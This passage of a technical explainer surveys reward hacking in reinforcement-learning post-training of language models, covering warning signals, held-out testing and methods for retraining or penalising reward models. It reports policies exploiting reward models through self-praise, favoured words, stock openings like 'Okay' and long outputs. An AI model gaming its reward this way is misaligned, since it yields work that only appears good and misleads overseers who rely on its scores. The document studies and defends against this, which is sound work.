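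The experiment also suggests an early warning sign. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. On the instruction-following data, the odds of the favoured words appearing were slightly higher in successful outputs, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful outputs as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The same pattern held on the health data. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers linked to success spread along with it, but using the warning sign requires a list of suspected features and some measure of real success.

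### Comparing the reward with a held-out test

Audit labels also measure how often the policy succeeds on its training prompts. In another majority-vote run in *Checking the Checkers*, the accuracy of the policy's samples fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. But a policy can do well on its training prompts and worse on others, so a developer also needs to test it on new prompts, using a separate source of scores.

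*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which comparing training reward with held-out accuracy gave the only clear warning. A 4-billion-parameter agent was trained to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward combined the correctness of the answer with a bonus for using the retrieved text and penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. Around step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The agent had learned to earn the reward for good searching without finding the right answer. Because this reward was a hand-written formula, the case shows why the comparison is useful but not how often learned rewards fail.

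Detecting such a drop requires a large test. The 95% margin of error on a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 5 points if each checkpoint answers 500 independent questions, and about 19 points if each answers 36. Verma's project at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two datasets at first, but 55.6% and 35.0% when the tests had 500 questions each.

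The test conditions also have to stay fixed. Two 500-question evaluations of one of Verma's models gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the drop in the run above. Verma lists several possible causes, including how the program extracts answers, but hasn't determined which is responsible. Scores vary a little even when the test is identical. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same checkpoint twice on MATH500 and got 74.85% and 73.90%.

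Using new prompts is not enough to make a test independent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, monitored its run on separate prompts every five steps, but a reward model scored the responses. Such a curve shows whether higher scores carry over to new prompts, but not whether the reward model is trustworthy, because an exploit that works on any prompt raises scores on both the training prompts and the separate ones.

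A different LLM judge may not be independent enough either. Wang and colleagues tested their instruction-following policies on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses to general questions.

| Feature that earned a bonus | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
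| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that had learned to praise itself scored highest on Arena-Hard, though the differences were small, even though it was the worst at following instructions. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have had no reason to stop the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policies had learned to exploit.

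### What each signal should trigger

| Signal | Response |
| --- | --- |
| More unfamiliar outputs, with no known scoring errors | Inspect a sample and keep training |
| Wrong scores in an audit, with steady held-out results | Relabel more outputs of the affected type |
| Rising reward while held-out results fall by more than the margin of error | Stop and audit the reward |
| Falling held-out results, with an exploit already common | Roll back to a checkpoint from before it spread |

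Unfamiliar outputs alone are a poor reason to stop a run, because the policy may have found a better method. Inspection should cover both low-scoring and high-scoring outputs. If it reveals a suspicious pattern, comparing the reward model's scores with trusted labels on outputs with and without the pattern can establish whether the reward model misjudges it. Pausing the run may be necessary if the pattern is spreading quickly and labels take days to arrive.

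A flat reward is harder to interpret. In Verma's runs, the training curves trailed real changes in the policy by about 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps meant little. Verma advises checking how many groups have identical rewards for all their outputs. If most do and held-out results are flat too, the policy is getting almost no signal, and the developer should change the prompts or the reward. If few do, it makes sense to wait.

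Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is appropriate when the policy has already learned the wrong behaviour, since correcting the reward won't immediately remove it. It can also help when the reward model has systematically under-scored a correct method, because an older checkpoint may still produce that method after training has made it too rare to sample. The checkpoint with the best held-out score isn't always early enough, because an exploit may have started to spread before the score fell, so the developer should also search older outputs for it.

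The reward also has to change before training resumes. When Verma's search agent collapsed at step 1,302, its outputs had become extremely long, so the first remedy was to double the maximum length. The agent collapsed again at step 1,416. The exploitation ended only after a revised reward formula made the extra points depend on a correct answer.

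## Retraining the reward model on what the policy produces

Verma could fix the search agent's reward by rewriting a formula, but correcting a learned reward model usually means retraining it on outputs like those the policy now produces. These outputs are easy to get because the policy generates them throughout the run, but information about how good they are is scarce. That information can come from new labels, an assumption, old labels, or the reward model's own scores. These sources differ most in whether they can correct a confident error that several reward models share, such as the scores of 7, 7 and 8 for the exploit.

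### New labels in rounds

Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents received new labels throughout training. Language-model developers more often work in rounds, an approach called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe one round as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts, and raters pick the better one.
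2. The developer trains a new reward model, either on these comparisons alone or on a mixture of new and old ones.
3. The developer trains a policy against the new reward model, or against a combination of all the reward models so far. This policy can start from the latest version or from the original one.
4. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round.

Retraining the reward model on what the policy produces has been traced to a 2022 project at Anthropic, which adopted the approach because its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, for which it had few comparisons.

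Wolf and colleagues studied the choices in steps 2 and 3 by running four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied 1,000 comparisons per round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high divergence for policies that restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

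Training on all the comparisons so far worked best, but most of the advantage probably came from having more data, which weakens the evidence for keeping old comparisons. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the latest round alone had 1,000. A fairer test kept the size constant by sampling from all the rounds, and training on this sample did only slightly better than training on the latest comparisons.

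Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights did not clearly beat using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The policy's starting point mattered more. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable approach. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, damage from an early round persisted, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, since a policy that always gives similar responses tries few alternatives. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimization. However, restarting from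 the original policy also discards whatever the previous policy learned correctly.

New labels can correct a confident shared error because they come from outside the reward models. But a comparison reveals that an exploit is bad only if one response contains it and the other doesn't. If a share $T$ of the policy's outputs contains the exploit, and both responses come from that policy, the share of useful comparisons is

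$$2T(1-T)$$

Two responses with the same exploit can teach the reward model which is better written, but not that both deserve a low score. A comparison is useful for that only when one response has the exploit and the other doesn't. If both responses come from the current policy, about 20 out of 1,000 comparisons are useful when the exploit appears in 1% of outputs, 500 when it appears in half, and only 2 when it appears in 99.9%. Comparing a new response with one from an older policy avoids this problem, because nearly every comparison then contrasts the exploit with something else. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy.

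The raters also have to recognise the error. If a confident tone raises their ratings as much as it raises the reward model's scores, more of their labels will only reinforce the error. Experiments that use a gold model in place of human raters can't reveal this problem.

### Treating every attempt as a failure

A robot can make far more attempts than a person has time to label. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which avoids this labelling by assuming that every state the policy visits is a failure. A person provides examples of success, such as camera images of an open drawer, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from the visited states. The classifier's output supplies the reward. As the policy changes, the classifier keeps training on the newly visited states.

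If training uses equal numbers of success examples and visited states, the best possible classifier gives a state $s$ the probability

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{success}}(s)}{p_{\text{success}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

where the two terms are how common the state is among the success examples and among the policy's states.

A frozen classifier might mistake a gripper that blocks the camera for an open drawer. Under VICE, the policy may find this state and collect some undeserved reward, but the state then enters the failure set. Since no success example looks like it, the best classifier gives it a success probability of zero. VICE can therefore correct even a very confident error without anyone having to notice the exploit or know why it worked.

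The same rule lowers the reward for real successes once the policy starts to reach them. The assumption that visited states are failures is nearly correct for an early policy but becomes mostly wrong as the policy improves. If a real success state makes up 10% of the examples, the best classifier gives it 0.91 when it makes up 1% of the policy's states, 0.50 at 10%, and 0.11 at 80%. If the policy's states come to match the examples exactly, the classifier gives every state 0.5, so the reward contains no information.

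But if the robot succeeds in opening the drawer in a way that looks unlike every example, the classifier learns to reject that success, just as it rejects the blocked camera. A developer can limit the damage by stopping the updates once the policy often succeeds, or by having a person check some of the high-scoring states and move real successes into the set of success examples.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

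Ackermann and colleagues' argument about misspecified reward models suggests a way to adapt one without any new labels. If the best fit depends on which outputs are common, the developer can retrain on the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the weight is

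$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the comparison counts six times. Multiplying each comparison's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss on comparisons between the current policy's own outputs.

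Ackermann and colleagues call the method off-policy corrected reward modeling. Retraining after every update would be too expensive, so they work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate how likely the current policy is to write each of the old responses, and retrain the reward model with the resulting weights.
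3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset PPO's baseline network, train the policy for another 100,000 samples, and repeat.

The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference response, after standard training with one reward model and after three stages of the new method. The first row averages three runs, and each of the others reports a single run.

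| Task and policy | Standard training | Three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement was large for summaries and small for chat. It also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra computation was modest: in one comparison, standard training took 549 minutes and the staged version took 653.

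The weights themselves probably had little to do with these gains. Exact weights leave very little usable data. A common estimate of how many equally weighted comparisons the data is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

If the second moment of the density ratio is 100 for a single response, it is 10,000 for a pair of independent responses to the same prompt. The experiment's 278,496 comparisons would then have an effective sample size of about 28.

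To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights in their language-model experiments:

$$w' = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no comparison's weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Even a comparison that has become a million times less likely has a weight of about 0.99, so retraining with these weights is almost the same as retraining without them.

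In an ablation on the summary task, standard training reached 59.6%, keeping the original reward model but moving the KL reference at each stage reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in this single run. Some of the rest may come from retraining itself rather than the weighting, since a second network trained on the same comparisons may not repeat all the accidental errors of the first. A run with a retrained but unweighted reward model would have tested this, but the ablation didn't include one. The earlier experiment with points on a plane used exact weights, so it is better evidence for the mechanism.

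Even with exact weights, reweighting can't create data for outputs that nobody compared, so it can correct a confident error only if the old labels already contradict it. If no old comparison contains an answer that stops after "Thought process:", there is no such comparison to weight more heavily. In the example of summaries whose true quality peaks at 100 words, more weight on summaries just under 100 words would flatten the reward model's straight line, so the policy would gain less reward by writing longer ones. But no weighting of those summaries could teach the reward model that quality falls beyond 100 words.

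### Matching old and new outputs

Domain adaptation trains the reward model on the policy's new outputs without anyone having to label them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which trains the reward model to represent new outputs the same way as labelled ones. Preferences learned from the labelled outputs should then apply to the new ones.

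DIAL adds a second output layer, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic gives each prompt and response a number $d(x, y)$ and trains to make the averages for old and new outputs as different as possible, while the network underneath trains to make them the same:

$$\min_{\text{network}}\;\max_{\text{critic}}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[d(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d(x, y)]$$

A further penalty keeps the critic's output from changing too steeply, so the difference approximates a standard measure of distance between distributions. At the same time, the reward layer learns from the old comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

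Most of the experiments transfer preferences between fixed datasets. When the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The researchers also ran a small experiment during reinforcement learning, with 227 training prompts that the policy should either answer or refuse. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to every prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy learned faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The result is encouraging, but deciding whether to answer or refuse is much simpler than most judgments of quality.

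Matching the distributions can also go wrong if the share of good outputs differs between the old and new data. Suppose half of the old responses were good, and 90% of the current ones contain an exploit. If DIAL minimizes the distance as intended and the two sets match perfectly, the network has to represent at least 40% of the current responses like good old ones, even though they contain the exploit. If the policy has improved instead, and 90% of its responses are good, a perfect match makes at least 40% of its responses look like bad old ones, even though they are good.

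Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related shortcut. Suppose the labelled task is to pick the vegetable from a list of fruit, and the new task is to pick the fruit from a list of vegetables. The network can match the two sets and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is wrong on every new example. They suggest more varied unlabelled data as a remedy. This can rule out some shortcuts, but unlabelled outputs contain no judgments to contradict a confident error. Successful matching also removes the differences that an outlier detector such as InfoRM's relies on.

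### Learning from the reward model's own scores

Two methods from 2026 update the reward model during the training run with labels that the reward model itself produces. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, R2M. R2M also gives the reward model's scoring layer a new input, the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. The researchers found that responses with similar hidden states tended to receive similar scores and the same preference label.

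After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps computation low. A second loss term pushes apart the scores of responses to the same prompt, because responses grow more alike late in training and tend to get nearly identical scores.

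The original reward model was 72.3% accurate on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model. Adding the untrained component reduced accuracy to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another, but after the run it had risen to 77.4% and 78.6%. Huang and colleagues also measured how often a language model preferred the trained Llama 3 policy's responses to a baseline's. The length-adjusted rate was 28.4% with a frozen reward model, 31.0% when only the scoring layer was updated from its own labels, and 34.5% with R2M. The rate was 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, so the hidden states evidently contained useful information.

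Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, choose the labels differently. Their method, SAVE, trains an extra output layer to predict $V(x)$, the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Each response then gets the label

$$\text{good if } r(x, y) - V(x) \ge 0, \qquad \text{bad otherwise}$$

SAVE leaves out responses close to the average, especially early in training, and discards prompts whose remaining responses are all above or all below it. The update raises the scores of good responses above $V(x)$ and lowers the scores of bad ones below it.

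SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on ordinary preference data raised it to 76.4%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does, but without hidden states, gave 76.1%. A fresh copy of the policy trained with the updated reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model and 53.3% for the policy that had trained alongside SAVE. The improvement therefore didn't depend on one particular policy's history, although the fresh copy was already a capable language model.

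A reward model can improve by learning from its own scores, possibly because its large score differences are usually right and training on them makes it more consistent on close calls. This works only while the large differences are reliable. Suppose a prompt's average score is 5, an exploit scores 7.3 and an honest answer scores 4. SAVE labels the exploit good and the honest answer bad. R2M records the exploit as the winner if these are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt. Either update widens the gap between the two scores. SAVE's filter doesn't prevent this, because it removes the responses with the least certain scores and keeps the confident mistakes.

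Huang and colleagues argue that the term R2M uses to spread out the scores doesn't create false distinctions, because random noise favours each of two equally good responses equally often and so cancels out. An exploit receives extra reward every time, so its error doesn't cancel. The hidden states could contain evidence against the exploit, but the reward model would need correct labels to learn to use it. Neither method has a source of such labels during the run, so both are better suited to keeping a sound reward model up to date than to repairing one the policy has begun to exploit.

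### Searching for errors in advance

A developer can look for exploits before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to find responses that a reward model scores too highly, then train the reward model on those responses as examples of what to reject. They use the separate policy only for this search and don't deploy it.

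The search uses two reward models, the one under test and a second for comparison. The search policy earns more reward for responses that the second model scores lower, provided the tested model scores them above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. A response enters the training data only if it passes this threshold and the gap between the two models' scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the gap for ordinary responses. Each selected response becomes the rejected half of a comparison, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the preferred half.

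This labelling is automatic, so the researchers had to check that the selected responses were bad. A gold model scored the ordinary response higher in 99% of the training pairs. For three leading reward models, four people compared samples without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed the error in 100% of the samples for the first reward model, 83% for the second and 79% for the third. Two LLM judges were less consistent. For the second reward model, one confirmed the error in 71% of the samples and the other in only 24%, perhaps because the same responses misled the judges too. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

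Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the usual comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. With this reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with a conventional one. The reward model's benchmark accuracy barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

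The method can correct an error that the tested model makes with complete confidence, as long as the comparison model doesn't share it. The search would miss the earlier exploit, with scores of 7, 7 and 8, because the models differ too little. But it could select the good novel output, with scores of 2, 6 and 7, and label it as bad if the third model is tested against the first. The human checks suggest that such mistakes were uncommon, but the search targeted outputs with very low scores from the comparison model and mostly found obvious nonsense. The mistakes would be more common if the comparison model underrated a particular correct method.

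### Penalties written during the run

Another way to bring in outside judgment is to leave the reward model alone and correct its score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, with their scores and a note of whether training is reinforcing each one. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller judge checks every new response against the list, and the reward becomes

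$$r_{\text{total}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The researchers tested Dynalize on replies to counselling patients and on short stories, with an external benchmark for each. The table gives the best score during the run and the score after 200 steps.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
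| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread at the same rate until a penalty covered it. Scores still fell a little after their peak, but less than they did without penalties. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. The policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, and adding penalties still helped.

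The language model that writes the penalties judges responses independently of the reward model, so it can correct a confident error, including one that a whole ensemble shares. But it has to recognise the habit as undesirable, so it would miss a flaw that most language models overlook. It could also penalise a good new style merely because the style is spreading.

A penalty of 0.5 removes the incentive for a habit that the reward model over-scores by 0.3, but not for one that it over-scores by 2. A penalty also works only while the policy still produces some responses without the habit. If all 16 responses to a prompt have the habit, the penalty lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty.

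### A moving target

Frequent retraining keeps the reward model up to date with the current policy, but it also changes the objective the policy is trained on. PPO's baseline network learns to predict rewards from one reward model, and its predictions become unreliable when that model is replaced. Ackermann and colleagues found that the network was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a change. Retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples gave a clearly worse result than retraining it every 100,000. GRPO has no baseline network, so it should be less affected.

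Retraining also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. If the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after an update, the policy may have improved, or the new reward model may give higher scores to the same outputs. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the level of the scores, so the second explanation is always possible. Scoring a fixed set of old outputs with each new reward model shows how much the scale has moved.

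Labels are usually the larger expense. Developers can concentrate them on outputs that score highly, are disputed or are quickly becoming more common, as long as they also label a random sample.

### Why old and poor samples belong in the data

As a policy improves, it stops producing the clumsy attempts it made early on. A reward model trained only on the latest outputs can then stop scoring such attempts as poor. This may do no visible harm while the policy remains competent, but it matters when the developer restarts the policy, trains a different one, or continues training long enough for the policy to repeat an old mistake. In the HalfCheetah experiments, reward models whose training data included few clips of poor attempts trained new policies badly.

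The density-ratio bound shows roughly how much keeping old data limits the reward model's error. If the developer pools equal numbers of outputs from four successive policies, on the same prompts, the ratio can't exceed 4 for any of them. The mean error on each policy's outputs is then at most twice the root mean squared error on the pool. If the developer keeps only the fourth policy's outputs, the ratio has no such limit for the first three. For example, a style that made up 20% of the first policy's outputs and 0.1% of the fourth's has a density ratio of 200.

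This helps explain why pooling the data and restarting the policy worked well together for Wolf and colleagues. Each restarted policy began with outputs like those in the first round of comparisons, then produced outputs like those in later rounds. A reward model trained on only the newest comparisons had to score the restarted policy's first outputs without having trained on any of the original policy's outputs.

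Deliberately poor samples can cover kinds of output that no version of the policy has produced. Examples include the opening phrases that Zhao and colleagues added to their judge's training data and the responses that Bukharin and colleagues searched for. Such samples need to vary, because a reward model trained on only one kind of nonsense may learn to reject only that kind.

Training on old outputs also protects against a feedback loop. When a policy starts to use a correct method less often and the reward model underrates that method, the next set of comparisons contains fewer examples of it. The new reward model then has less evidence of the method's value and may underrate it further. Self-labelling strengthens the loop because the few remaining examples enter the training data marked as bad.

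Keeping old comparisons preserves the evidence that the method was good. Saved checkpoints of the policy allow a rollback and can also supply new examples of the method for raters to compare with current outputs.
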